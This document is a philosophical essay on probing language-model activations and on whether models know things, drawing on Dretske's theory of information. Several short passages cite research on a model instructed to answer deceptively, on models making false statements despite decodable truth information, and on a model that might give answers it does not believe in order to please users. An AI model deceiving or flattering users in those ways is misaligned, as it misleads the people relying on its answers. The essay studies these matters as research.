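If p is 2, only the overall size of the push matters, and neither direction is special. If p is greater than 2, an even mixture needs a larger push to have the same effect. In six language models, p was typically about 2.3 for directions that stood for concepts such as gender, sentiment and particular languages, and about 2 for random directions. At 2.3, an even mixture needs a push only about 5 percent larger. But the concept directions probably only approximated the models' own. In a toy network with known features, p was between 3 and 3.4, and it fell towards 2 as the researchers turned the directions away from the true ones.

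This is the sort of evidence that Shea would want, although a special response does not show that the direction helps the model perform its task. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim mention other explanations for such a response, such as that models generally tend to correct unusual activations. In preliminary experiments, they also found directions with a high p that did not otherwise behave like features. So passing the test is not enough to show that a direction is a feature, though the test can count against a proposed one.

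Some features may not be single directions. Shi and colleagues discuss models whose activations arrange the days of the week in a circle. An autoencoder can cover the circle with many directions, each for a small part of it, and different runs may divide it differently. If the later layers use a day's position on the circle, a use-based theory can assign content to the whole circle, however a dictionary divides it. Egan would see the choice of dictionary as a matter of what researchers find useful, which is close to Paulo and Belrose's conclusion.

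## Information that is present and information that can be used

If a language model's activations determine the whole prompt, as Nikolaou and colleagues found, they also determine every fact that follows from the prompt. A probe that recovers one of these facts therefore doesn't show that the network has done anything with it. For example, a list of Othello moves determines the board position, so any activation that preserves the moves also determines the position, even in a network with random weights.

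The general rule here is the data-processing inequality. If T is a property of a text, R is an activation and c is any function, then

I(T; c(R)) ≤ I(T; R)

Computing something from R can lose information about T but cannot add any. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, applied this to BERT, an early language model. BERT computes its activations from the text, so they cannot contain more information about the text's grammar than the text does. Pimentel and colleagues also assumed that different texts always produce different activations. Under that assumption no information is lost, so the activations contain exactly as much information about the grammar as the text does.

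Researchers often worry that a probe has learned to do a task itself instead of finding the answer in the activations. Pimentel and colleagues reply that there is no difference between the two in terms of mutual information, and that the best probe is the most accurate one, however complex. But they accept that, on this view, a perfect probe would give us information about language but none about BERT.

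Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word a fixed vector whatever its context. Their probes recovered more information about parts of speech from BERT in only five of eleven languages, and slightly less in the other six. The lower estimates cannot reflect the true amounts, because anyone who could identify the word from BERT's activation could look up its fastText vector. They attribute these estimates to the limited data for training the probes, and conclude that researchers should study how easy information is to extract.

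### What a limited reader can extract

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) starts with the example of intercepting an enemy's coded messages. By Shannon's measure, the messages contain a lot of information about the enemy's plans, since unlimited computation would reveal those plans, but they are useless to anyone who can't break the code.

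Xu and colleagues therefore measure information relative to a class of readers, V. Each reader f takes an observation x and gives a probability f[x](y) to every possible answer y. The remaining uncertainty is the lowest average surprisal that any reader in the class can achieve:

H_V(Y | X) = min over f in V of the average of log₂ (1 / f[x](y))

Usable information is the amount by which seeing X lowers this figure:

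I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

H_V(Y) is the lowest average surprisal a reader in V can achieve without the observation. If V contains every possible reader, usable information equals mutual information. For the 1,000 prompts, an unlimited reader of the whole activation gets the full 0.47 bits about whether a prompt is French, and a reader who can use only the "on" or "off" reading gets 0.30 bits.

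A small example shows how a layer can increase usable information. Suppose half of a set of prompts are in French and half in English, and half of each group ask for an answer in French and half for one in English. In an early layer, x₁ is 1 if the prompt is in French, and x₂ is 1 if the answer should be in French. The model has to switch languages when exactly one of x₁ and x₂ is 1, a condition called exclusive-or. The next layer computes h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁).

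| Prompt | Answer | x₁, x₂ | h₁, h₂ | Switch? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | No |
| French | English | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | Yes |
| English | French | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | Yes |
| French | French | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | No |

A linear probe on the early layer assigns "switch" the probability σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b). The sum of w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b over the two "yes" rows is w₁ + w₂ + 2b, and the sum over the two "no" rows is the same. Any weights that make the probe more confident about the "yes" rows therefore make it wrong about the "no" rows by at least as much. The probe can do no better than answer 0.5 every time, so its usable information is zero, even though x₁ and x₂ together determine the answer.

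In the next layer, h₁ + h₂ is 1 when the model has to switch and 0 otherwise, so a linear probe can extract the full bit. The layer no longer distinguishes the first row from the last, so the information about the row falls from 2 bits to 1.5. The data-processing inequality still holds, because the mutual information with "switch" is 1 bit in both layers.

Usable information can also decrease in later layers. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a linear probe that distinguished true statements from false ones with 94 percent accuracy at layer 12 of Llama-3-8B. In later layers, the information was either lost or no longer linearly separable. The latter seems more likely, since an activation that identifies the statement also contains the information about whether it is true.

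We can find out what a network has contributed by comparing how well the same class of readers does on the activations and on the raw input. *Decodable but Not Actionable* (2026) studies how language models handle geometric sketches written as text, and it includes such a baseline along with controls that use shuffled labels and randomly initialised models.

### The Xerox principle and objectivity

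Dretske's Xerox principle fails for usable information, even when every link in the chain is perfect. A linear reader can compute h₁ and h₂ from the early layer without error, since h₁ is 1 exactly when x₁ − x₂ is above 0.5, and likewise for h₂. It can also compute "switch" from h₁ and h₂, but not from the early layer. This differs from the gradual decay that Suppes described, because nothing here is noisy. The chain works only because someone applies linear readers to the early layer, thresholds their outputs and applies another linear reader to the results, and the combined procedure is not linear.

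The principle would hold for perfect links if V contained every reader that we could build by joining its members. A class of single-layer readers doesn't meet this condition, but the class of all possible readers does, which is why strict information still obeys the principle.

Usable information also seems less objective than Dretske wanted. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) calls it "observer-relative". Dretske thought that smoke indicates fire whether or not anyone can work that out, but a coded message has usable information only for certain readers. Still, once we specify the readers and the prompts, everyone should get the same figure for the amount of usable information, and a reader who thinks a layer is uninformative may be wrong. Scarantino claims this kind of objectivity for information relative to background data.

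Dretske could keep strict information as the objective notion and treat usability as a further fact about who can benefit from it. This is consistent, but usability would then explain most of what a network achieves. His idea of converting information from analog to digital form is similar to usability but not the same. If the second layer passed on x₁ and x₂ along with h₁ and h₂, a linear reader could extract "switch", but the activation would still carry "switch" only in analog form because it would also carry more specific facts.

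### Has the probe learned the task?

A powerful probe may compute something that the network itself does not. To test for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, assigned every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, so that "cat" might always count as a verb. They then trained probes to predict these labels from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. Because the labels are random, a probe can succeed only by memorising the label for each word.

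A linear probe predicted 97.2 percent of the real part-of-speech labels correctly and 71.2 percent of the random ones. A probe with a hidden layer got 97.3 and 92.8 percent. Because the second probe did almost as well on random labels, its success on the real ones is weak evidence that ELMo had organised its activations by part of speech.

Pimentel and colleagues object that memorising words is part of knowing a language, so we shouldn't reject a probe for being good at it. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on random labels comes from the probe alone. The doubt seems justified, because the probe still has to identify the word from the activation, and some activations make that easier than others. Control tasks therefore measure both the probe's power and how easily words can be identified from the activations.

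Researchers now adapt the controls to whatever shortcut they are worried about. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes on activations from a model's written reasoning to predict whether patching an activation (copying it into another run) would succeed. Patching succeeded more often with activations from early in the reasoning, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. The control therefore shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes beat this control, so they had found something besides position. The average margin was about 0.28 for the probes on a Llama model and 0.26 for those on a Qwen model, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

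In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) measure the effort a probe needs as well as its accuracy. Suppose Alice has a set of activations with their labels, and Bob has only the activations. Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. A good probe lets her compress them, but Bob doesn't have the probe, so the bits needed to convey it count toward the total. In one version, she sends a small batch of labels uncompressed. They each train the same probe on that batch, then use it to encode and decode the next, and so on. If the labels follow a simple pattern in the activations, the probe learns it early and the total stays small.

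For ELMo's first layer, a standard probe scored 97.5 percent on real parts of speech and 91.9 percent on random ones. The gap was much wider in the number of kilobits needed to send the labels, which was 85 for the real ones and 470 for the random ones. This number also varied much less with the size of the probe than accuracy did. This reduces the problem of choosing a reader, although Alice and Bob still have to agree on a type of probe and how to train it.

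### Erasing what a probe finds

Even an easily extracted fact may be one that the network ignores. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested for use by erasing facts from BERT's final activations. They trained a linear probe for a property, removed the directions it relied on, trained another on what remained, and continued until no linear probe could beat guessing the commonest answer. They then measured how well BERT predicted words from the altered activations, and compared this with removing the same number of random directions:

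| Property | Probe accuracy | Word accuracy before | Property erased | Random directions erased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Part of speech (12 types) | 92.3% | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 94.1% | 7.1% | 12.3% |

Probes identified the start of a phrase with accuracy well above the 59 percent expected from guessing, but erasing this information did not hurt BERT's performance. Information about parts of speech clearly mattered. Erasing grammatical relations appeared to cause the largest drop, but the procedure removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and removing 738 random ones did nearly as much damage. Across six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much erasing the property hurt performance.

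The result about phrases is limited because it comes from a test in which BERT could see the words it was predicting. When the researchers hid those words, as BERT's training mostly did, erasing information about where phrases start lowered accuracy from 57.7 to 56.9 percent, while erasing information at random lowered it to 57.5. Elazar and colleagues also suggest that earlier layers may already have used the phrase boundaries. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) replaces their method with ones meant to remove the target property more precisely.

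In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied an existing probe for truth whose direction was already known to affect Gemma-2-9B's answers. They told the model to answer true-or-false questions deceptively and used a sparse autoencoder to split its activations into 16,384 directions. They ranked these directions by how closely they aligned with the probe and, separately, by how strongly they affected the model's preference for "True" over "False". The top 200 in each ranking had only 22 directions in common, though chance would produce two or three.

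Removing 16 of the shared directions changed the answers to 13 percent of the statements, and removing 54 changed 27 percent. Removing directions that ranked highly only for the probe changed 6 percent, and removing random ones changed 1 percent. Some of this gap is expected because the researchers picked the shared directions partly for their effect on the answers. When they chose directions using half the statements and tested them on the other half, the gap narrowed to 12.2 percent for shared directions and 8.5 percent for probe-only ones. The experiment suggests that a probe can point in a direction the model uses, even though much of what the probe picks up has little effect on the answer.

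*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) reports a more complete failure. A probe distinguished true premises from false ones in Minerva-7B with 77 percent accuracy, but altering activations along the probe's direction did not engage the mechanism behind the model's false statements. This does not show that the model ignores the information, because a probe with that accuracy might have found only a rough approximation of the direction the model uses.

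### Harding's three criteria

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, uses probes and interventions to test whether activations represent a property, in the sense that matters for explaining what a system does. Harding proposes three criteria:

- **Information.** The activations carry information about the property. The test is whether some probe can predict it accurately enough.
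- **Use.** The system uses that information to perform its task. The test is to alter an activation so that probes for the property become less certain, while probes for other properties give nearly the same answers as before. If the system's output gets worse, it was using the information.
- **Misrepresentation.** The activation can be wrong about the property. The test is to alter it so that probes for the property move towards the true answer, again leaving other properties alone. If the output improves, the original activation misrepresented the input.

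Harding's example is a model that wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, perhaps because it represents "waltzes" as a verb. If so, changing the activation until probes classify the word as a noun should make the model more likely to classify the sentence as grammatical.

The same test could settle whether the French direction's false alarms are errors. The researcher could take a Spanish prompt that triggers the direction and lower the activation's value along that direction until probes no longer classify the prompt as French. If the model then predicts the next word better, the activation had misrepresented the prompt. If the predictions stay the same, the false alarm was an error only according to her label.

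It is hard to change one property without changing others. Lowering the French reading, for example, might also make the text look less accented. Harding admits that nobody can check every other property, and allows that when two properties are too closely correlated to separate, it may be indeterminate which one the activations represent. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) scores interventions by how completely they change the target property and how little they change others. It combines the two scores with a harmonic mean, so an intervention that does nothing scores zero even though it leaves everything else intact. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) compares four methods in this way, but it scores them with further probes, so the results still depend on what those probes can detect.

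### From near-perfect probes to representation

Goldstein and Levinstein infer representation more directly from probe results. They think that if a classifier given only the activations can almost always detect whether a cat is present, the activations probably represent the cat. Their main example is Li and colleagues' Othello network, for which the probe error rate was 1.7 percent.

High probe accuracy alone can't support the conclusion that a network represents the Othello board. A perfect probe might recover the moves from the activations and apply the rules of the game itself, and it could do the same with an untrained network. Someone who thinks that representing a fact is just carrying information about it could still draw the conclusion, but would have to say that untrained networks represent the board too.

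Goldstein and Levinstein raise this worry themselves and answer it with evidence from interventions. When researchers edited the activations so that the probe decoded a different board, the network's predicted moves changed to match. This is good evidence that the network uses the information, and much stronger evidence for representation than the 1.7 percent figure.

The example also shows how much the choice of reader and question matters. Li and colleagues needed nonlinear probes to reach that accuracy, and linear probes did far worse at telling black from white. Neel Nanda and others later found that linear probes work well for telling whether a piece belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. A piece's colour depends on which of the two it belongs to and whose turn it is, in the same way that "switch" depends on x₁ and x₂. So the network seems to have organised the board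 by "mine" and "yours", with the nonlinear probes working out colour from that and whose turn it was.

### Which readers count?

The early layer's usable information about switching languages is zero bits for linear readers and one bit for readers with a hidden layer. If nothing makes one class of readers the right one, it seems arbitrary to say that the early layer lacks usable information or that the next layer creates it.

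Arguably, the readers that matter are the network's own later layers. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022), in *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, propose that a probe should have exactly the same form as the component that reads the activations. They built a probe with the form of an attention head and trained it to recover the grammatical structure of English sentences. They estimated that a sentence contains an average of 31.2 bits about its structure, of which the probe could extract 28.0 from BERT. A more restricted probe modelled on earlier work extracted only 23, so using the wrong probe can lead researchers to considerably underestimate what a component could use. An untrained BERT did not give similar results, which suggests that training made the structure accessible.

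Then Pimentel and colleagues examined BERT's actual attention heads and found that none produced a pattern closely resembling the grammatical structure. Several heads may process the structure together, but the experiment shows only that a head of this form could use the information. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) makes a similar comparison at the end of the network, where a model's output layer is linear and so has the same form as a linear probe. When models were asked which of two things causes the other, they could encode the answer in a form that a probe could read even though their yes-or-no answers failed to express it.

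The reply also doesn't specify how much of the network counts as the reader. It could be the next layer or all the remaining layers up to the output. If it is all the remaining layers, usable information can never increase from one layer to the next. Whatever layers 22 to 40 could extract from layer 21's output, layers 21 to 40 could extract from layer 20's, because layer 21 could do what it already does. The increase in the language example appears only because we applied the same linear reader to both layers. That reader is a sensible choice for measuring how close a fact is to a form the output layer can use, but a poor one for measuring what the rest of the network could work out.

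The choice of readers depends on the question, much as the choice of prompts does, but this doesn't make the answers arbitrary. A figure for usable information needs a stated class of readers, and it measures only what some member of that class could do.

To find out what the later layers do, we have to keep their weights fixed, which leaves a single function and no class of functions to choose. That function processes many properties at once and outputs predictions about the next word, not a label such as "French" or "not French". Harding therefore uses probes as stand-ins for the ways the later layers might read a property, and considers it an open question which probes are plausible stand-ins. A researcher can narrow the list by altering the activation along each probe's direction and checking whether the model's predictions change.

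## Knowledge as belief caused by information, applied to AI systems

Suppose a language model answers "French", and interventions show that its later layers used information in its activations to produce that answer. Does the model know that the prompt is French? On Dretske's definition, someone knows that s is F if and only if they believe that s is F and the information that s is F causes or causally sustains that belief. He means strict information, so the belief must come from a signal that guarantees its truth. He offers the definition only for perceptual knowledge, such as seeing that something is a dog, so we have to extend it to cover what a model gets from text.

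### Knocks and elephants

Dretske holds that information causes a belief when the features of a signal that carry the information cause the belief. In his example, a friend has agreed to announce herself by three quick knocks, a pause, and three more. The pattern of the knocks carries the information that she is at the door, while their loudness and pitch do not. If the pattern makes you believe that she has arrived, the information has caused your belief, and you know she is there. If you would have believed it on hearing any knock, and someone else could have been knocking, you do not know she is there, even though your belief is true and you heard the right pattern.

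Information causes a belief when the properties of the signal that carry the information produce the belief. This requirement is very useful for neural networks, where the whole activation almost certainly determines the prompt and therefore its language. Suppose the model answers "French" whenever the French direction is on. For a French prompt, the whole activation carries the information that the prompt is French. But the model answers "French" because the direction is on, and when it is on there is still a 0.32 chance that the prompt is in another language. The model is like someone who expects their friend whenever anyone knocks. If only French prompts could pass the raised threshold, and the model answered "French" only above it, the information would cause the answer.

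The definition does not require justification. Dretske says that if a half-full bottle of wine is in front of you in good light, you can see that there is wine left and need no reasons or evidence. He also wanted to allow that a frog or his dog might know things, without supposing that they can weigh evidence. Under this definition, a language model would not have to defend its answer to know it either.

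A knower does not have to be reliable in general, either. Dretske imagines a man who believes almost anything people tell him, such as that there are three elephants in your backyard. If he looks into the yard and sees three elephants, he knows they are there, even though he could also have come to believe it just by being told. Similarly, a model that makes up answers to many questions could still know the answer to another.

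But you would not learn about the elephants from the gullible man, because he would have told you the same thing after hearing a rumour. His belief does not carry the information that caused it. The same is true of a model that accepts everything in its documents. It may know a fact from a reliable document, but a user who relies on its answer does not know that fact unless something ensures that the model sees only reliable documents.

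### Hidden sheep and losing tickets

In 1963, the philosopher Edmund Gettier argued that a justified true belief can fall short of knowledge. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar et al., 2024) describes a well-known example. John sees a dog in a field, mistakes it for a sheep, and concludes that there is a sheep in the field. There is one, but he can't see it. His belief is true and justified, but he does not know that there is a sheep in the field.

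Dretske thinks such cases arise because people can have excellent reasons for believing something false and then infer something true from it. But they cannot have the information that something is true when it is false. John never had the information that the animal in front of him was a sheep, because it was a dog, and seeing a dog does not guarantee that a sheep is hiding nearby. For the same reason, a model would not know the total of a bill if it misread two prices and got the total right only because the errors cancelled out.

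Dretske's lottery example raises a similar problem for theories based on justification. Before the draw, each holder of a losing ticket has very strong grounds for believing, correctly, that it will lose. If strong grounds and truth were enough for knowledge, the holder would know that the ticket will lose. On Dretske's theory the holder does not know this, because nothing they have seen rules out winning.

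### Painted mules

Most philosophers accept some version of closure, the principle that if you know one thing, know that it entails another, and believe the other on that basis, you know the other too. Dretske rejected closure. In his best-known example, you see a zebra at the zoo. If the animal is a zebra, it is not a cleverly painted mule. But such a mule would look the same, so you cannot see that the animal is not one. Dretske thought you could know that it is a zebra without knowing that it is not a painted mule.

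Jäger (2004), in *Skepticism, Information, and Closure*, argues that Dretske's own definition of information rules this out. If r is the animal's appearance and k is what you already know, the appearance carries the information that it is a zebra only if

P(zebra | r, k) = 1

No zebra is a painted mule, so P(not a painted mule | r, k) is also 1. The definition also requires P(not a painted mule | k) to be below 1. Jäger thinks Dretske has to accept that it is, because Dretske agrees with the sceptic that we are not entitled to be certain that such possibilities are false. So the appearance carries the information that the animal is not a painted mule. If you infer this from its being a zebra, the appearance is also a cause of your belief, so you know that the animal is not a painted mule. Anyone who says you cannot know this must then deny that you know it is a zebra.

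According to Jäger, Dretske agreed that these arguments were on target but was optimistic about repairing the theory. In a published 2006 reply, Dretske denied that a fact always carries the information that its logical consequences hold. His channel conditions suggest how this could be true. If the absence of painted mules is one of the conditions held fixed, its probability is 1 before you look, so looking cannot give you the information that there are no painted mules.

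This blocks Jäger's argument, but it has an awkward result. "It is a zebra and not a painted mule" is true in exactly the same circumstances as "it is a zebra". The animal's appearance therefore carries the information that it is a zebra and not a painted mule, but not the information that it is not a painted mule. The case of the thermometer and the bridge has the same structure. It is hard to accept that someone could know a conjunction without being able to know one of its parts.

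The same dispute arises for a model that reads a log listing a room's temperature as 30°C. If the room is at 30°C, the log is not a forgery that shows 30°C for a room at 20°C. On Dretske's view, the model could know the temperature without knowing that the log is not such a forgery. If closure holds, a model that can infer the second fact from the first either knows both or knows neither.

### Four true answers

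In each of the following cases, a language model gives a true answer. We can assume for now that its answers express beliefs.

**A fact in the prompt.** A user pastes in a railway notice that the 9:15 train leaves from platform 4, then asks for the platform. The activations carry the information that the notice gives platform 4. They also carry the information that the train leaves from there, provided the railway would not have issued the notice if this were false. To find out whether this information causes the answer, we can change the 4 to a 7 and ask again. If the model still answers 4, perhaps because its training data often mentioned that platform, the information reached the model but did not cause its answer. *KScope*, a set of statistical tests of language models' knowledge, treats the context and the memory stored in the weights as separate sources that can conflict. Across nine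 models, supporting context narrowed the gaps in their knowledge, so models do often use information in the prompt.

Thousands of texts state that Paris is the capital of France, and the model has learned to answer "Paris" when asked for the capital. Here we have to count the weights as part of the signal and ask how they would have differed if France had a different capital. If we treated them as fixed channel conditions, as we did earlier, the model would answer "Paris" whatever the capital was, so its answer would carry no information about the capital.

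Agreement between sources helps only if the sources are independent. Suppose there are two equally likely answers and each source is right 90 percent of the time. If ten independent sources agree, the chance that they are wrong is about 1 in 3.5 billion. If nine of them copied the tenth, it is still 1 in 10. Even with independent sources, some chance of error remains, and the lottery shows that a tiny chance can prevent knowledge. Dretske would have to say that every atlas and newspaper being wrong about the capital of France is not a relevant possibility. This seems reasonable, because if France had a different capital, those texts would have named it. In contrast, a person's evidence about a lottery ticket would be the same whether the ticket wins or loses.

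Correct answers about facts that change are harder to count as knowledge, because a model's weights stay the same after training. Suppose a footballer leaves his club after the model's training ends, then returns just before someone asks where he plays. The model names the right club, but like a stopped clock that happens to show the right time, it would have given the same answer if he hadn't returned.

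Suppose a well-calibrated model gives a true answer with 94 percent confidence, so 94 percent of its answers at that level are right. If the process that produced the answer left a 6 percent chance of error, the model does not know that the answer is true. Similarly, knowing that a ball came from Dretske's bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones is not enough to know that it is red. At most, the model knows that its answer is 94 percent likely to be true.

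But calibration describes a group of answers, which may have different causes. Suppose a model gives 100 answers at the same confidence level. Strict information causes 88 of them, and the model guesses the other 12 between two equally likely options, getting 6 right. It is right 94 times and knows 88 of the answers. It could also be right 94 times without knowing any of the answers. Fierro and colleagues mention a proposal to use a calibrated model's probabilities to distinguish its knowledge from its mere beliefs, but these probabilities alone cannot distinguish the two cases.

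Suppose a company announces that its new brakes passed a safety test. They did pass, but the company would have made the announcement even if they had failed. A model whose only source is this announcement outputs that the brakes passed. The announcement causes the output but does not change the probability that the brakes passed, so it carries no information about the result, even on the graded view. The model therefore does not know that the brakes passed.

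Suppose the developers later train the model on the test laboratory's report, which would have been different if the brakes had failed. The answer stays the same, but it may now be knowledge, because Dretske allows information to sustain a belief that something else produced. The developers could check whether the report sustains the answer by training a copy of the model without the announcement. Methods that estimate how much each training document contributed to an answer require less computation but test this less directly.

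### From a bridge to an answer

Most of what a language model learns about the world reaches it through many intermediaries. A woman sees a bridge collapse and tells a reporter, who writes an article. A website copies the article, a developer trains a model on the website, and the model's answer to a user is that the bridge collapsed. By the Xerox principle, the answer carries the information that the bridge collapsed if every link in the chain passes that information on, however long the chain is.

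Goldstein and Levinstein appeal to a causal chain of this kind when they answer sceptics who think a model that receives only text cannot represent the world. Cats cause text about cats, which causes activations in the model. This may be enough for the model to represent cats, but on Dretske's account the chain must meet further conditions for the model to know anything about them.

Suppose the reporter invents 1 in 20 of his stories about collapsing bridges, and every later step passes his stories on accurately. The probability that the bridge collapsed, given the model's answer that it did, is then 0.95, and more copying cannot raise it. A later step can raise it only if it includes an independent check of the facts. If an editor phones the bridge authority before printing each story, the information that the bridge collapsed can reach the article through her.

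Someone who knows the truth can also break the chain. If the woman who saw the collapse also repeats every rumour as though she had seen the events herself, she still knows that the bridge collapsed. But her report does not carry that information, so a model trained on it does not gain her knowledge.

Training is also a link in the chain. If most of what a model has read about obscure bridges concerns collapses, it may say for that reason that a particular obscure bridge collapsed, even if every text is accurate. It will sometimes be right, but not because of any report about that bridge. This habit may also prevent the model from knowing about better-documented bridges, depending on what produces its answers. If a separate mechanism retrieves the well-documented collapses, the guesses about obscure bridges matter no more than the gullible man's other beliefs. If one mechanism produces both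 kinds of answer, the model may be unable to know about either kind of bridge. Dretske's definition does not specify how finely to distinguish mechanisms, although experiments on the network can show which parts its answers share.

### What would count as a belief

A system can receive information without forming a belief. Dretske describes glancing around a room and seeing 28 people. Your experience carries the information that there are 28, but you did not count them, so you do not believe that there are 28. Similarly, the activation for a prompt that lists 28 names carries the information that there are 28, even if the model cannot output the correct count. For Dretske, a belief is an internal state that has acquired the role of carrying a particular fact in digital form and that helps determine behaviour.

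Interpretationists, such as Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, hold that a system has beliefs and desires if these best explain its behaviour, whatever is going on inside it. Representationalists, such as Fodor and Dretske, also require an internal state with the right content and causal role. Goldstein and Levinstein require both internal representations and stable dispositions to act. They think language models have the representations but consider the evidence about dispositions inconclusive.

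Small changes in wording can greatly change a language model's answers, which is a problem on either view. If a model answers that a bridge collapsed when asked one way, and that it didn't when asked another, it is not clear that the model believes either answer. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that each conversation might involve a separate agent with its own beliefs. Alternatively, the model might have a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes give answers it does not believe. It could then still have beliefs, but we could no longer tell what they are from its answers.

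The philosopher Grace Helton argues that a state is a belief only if it can change in response to strong evidence against it. This seems to exclude anything stored in a model's weights, which are fixed after training. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that models respond to new evidence within a conversation, so states in the activations could still be beliefs. If so, a model told that the train leaves from platform 4 could believe it. What its weights store about Paris would become a belief only when a question brought it into the activations.

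Goldstein and Levinstein also consider whether a model with beliefs would have to distinguish internally between true and false claims and use that distinction to produce its output. Some researchers have reported finding such a distinction, but Levinstein and others argue that these studies are flawed.

Chalmers proposes a more ambitious project, thought logging. A thought-logging system would take a description of an AI system's computations, and perhaps of its surroundings, and list the AI's beliefs, desires and similar states over time. A log of beliefs alone could not identify knowledge, because a lucky guess and a fact read from a reliable notice could have identical entries. Chalmers also suggests recording the mechanism behind each state where possible. This would help show what caused a belief, but we would still need to look outside the network to find out whether the cause carried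 information.

### Other accounts of what models know

Dretske counts a belief as knowledge only if information caused it. Yildirim and Paul (2023), in *From task structures to world models*, instead start from abilities. They grant language models "instrumental knowledge", which consists in having certain abilities, and ask how it relates to the "worldly knowledge" that people have. They take appropriate answers as evidence that a model has inferred the structure of a task, which may reflect things and processes in the world. Goddu, Noë and Thompson, in *LLMs don’t know anything*, reply that this treats language models as agents when they are only models. Dretske could agree that a system without beliefs has no knowledge. But he would also deny knowledge to an agent that gave the right answer about the brakes after reading only the company's announcement, however skilfully it used that answer.

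Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, focuses more on the mechanism behind a model's answers. She adapts the philosopher Martin Davies's 1990 account of tacit knowledge, which lies between explicitly storing a rule and merely behaving as the rule requires. A network that correctly sorts pictures of cats and dogs may fit both a rule about ears and a rule about pupils, so its behaviour alone does not show which rule guides it. A network tacitly knows that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris only if all its answers that depend on this fact have a common internal cause, so a network that had memorised each answer separately would not qualify.

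Davies thought that networks with distributed activations could not meet his conditions, because a word such as "coffee" produces different patterns in different contexts, and those patterns share nothing that could trigger a common mechanism. Budding replies that the patterns need only be close together. Her main evidence comes from experiments in which Kevin Meng and colleagues edited the weights of language models, including GPT-J, to change single facts, such as the city where the Eiffel Tower stands. The models' answers to paraphrased questions usually changed too, while most unrelated answers stayed the same. Budding calls this evidence preliminary. Later researchers found that editing other layers worked about as well, so a successful edit does not show where the model had stored the fact.

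Budding leaves open whether tacit knowledge is knowledge in any stronger sense. None of her conditions requires the stored fact to be true. A model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome could meet them as well as it did before the edit, but on Dretske's theory it could not know that the tower is in Rome. Her conditions are more useful for identifying the internal state that causes a group of answers. We could then ask whether information produced that state.

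Fierro and colleagues turn five definitions of knowledge from philosophy into tests for language models. The definitions are true belief as part of a consistent set of beliefs, justified true belief, knowledge as a basic notion that we cannot analyse further, belief that results from intellectual virtue, and belief that helps to make correct predictions. They also surveyed 105 people, about half of them philosophers and just over a third computer scientists:

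| Response | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Agree with the justified true belief definition | 47% | 57% |
| Agree with the intellectual virtue definition | 62% | 57% |
| Language models know things now | 11% | 34% |
| Language models do not know things now | 54% | 31% |
| Language models could know things in theory | 24% | 55% |
| Language models could not know things in theory | 33% | 21% |

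The other respondents were neutral about the definitions or disagreed with them, and were undecided about language models or found the question unclear. The figures for computer scientists come from only 38 people, so they are fairly rough.

The definitions can give different results for the same model. Fierro and colleagues asked a small version of Llama 3 whether platypuses are mammals, and it answered yes. It also answered that platypuses lay eggs and that mammals do not, so by the first definition it did not know that platypuses are mammals. But it gave a good step-by-step explanation of why they are, so by the second definition it did know. The contradiction seems a weak reason to conclude that the model didn't know, since many people would also say that mammals don't lay eggs, meaning that they usually don't. The explanation doesn't settle the question either, because a model can produce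 a good explanation that played no part in its original answer. On Dretske's theory, we would have to find out what caused the answer.

The test for intellectual virtue proposed by Fierro and colleagues comes closer to Dretske's account. It traces an answer to training data that contains the fact, then uses a linear probe to check whether the model distinguishes reliable data from unreliable data. Dretske would require the source to be reliable, but would not require the model to recognise this. A model that believed every document it read would fail the test even when its answer came from an accurate document, but Dretske could still say that it knew the answer, just as the gullible man knows about the elephants he can see.
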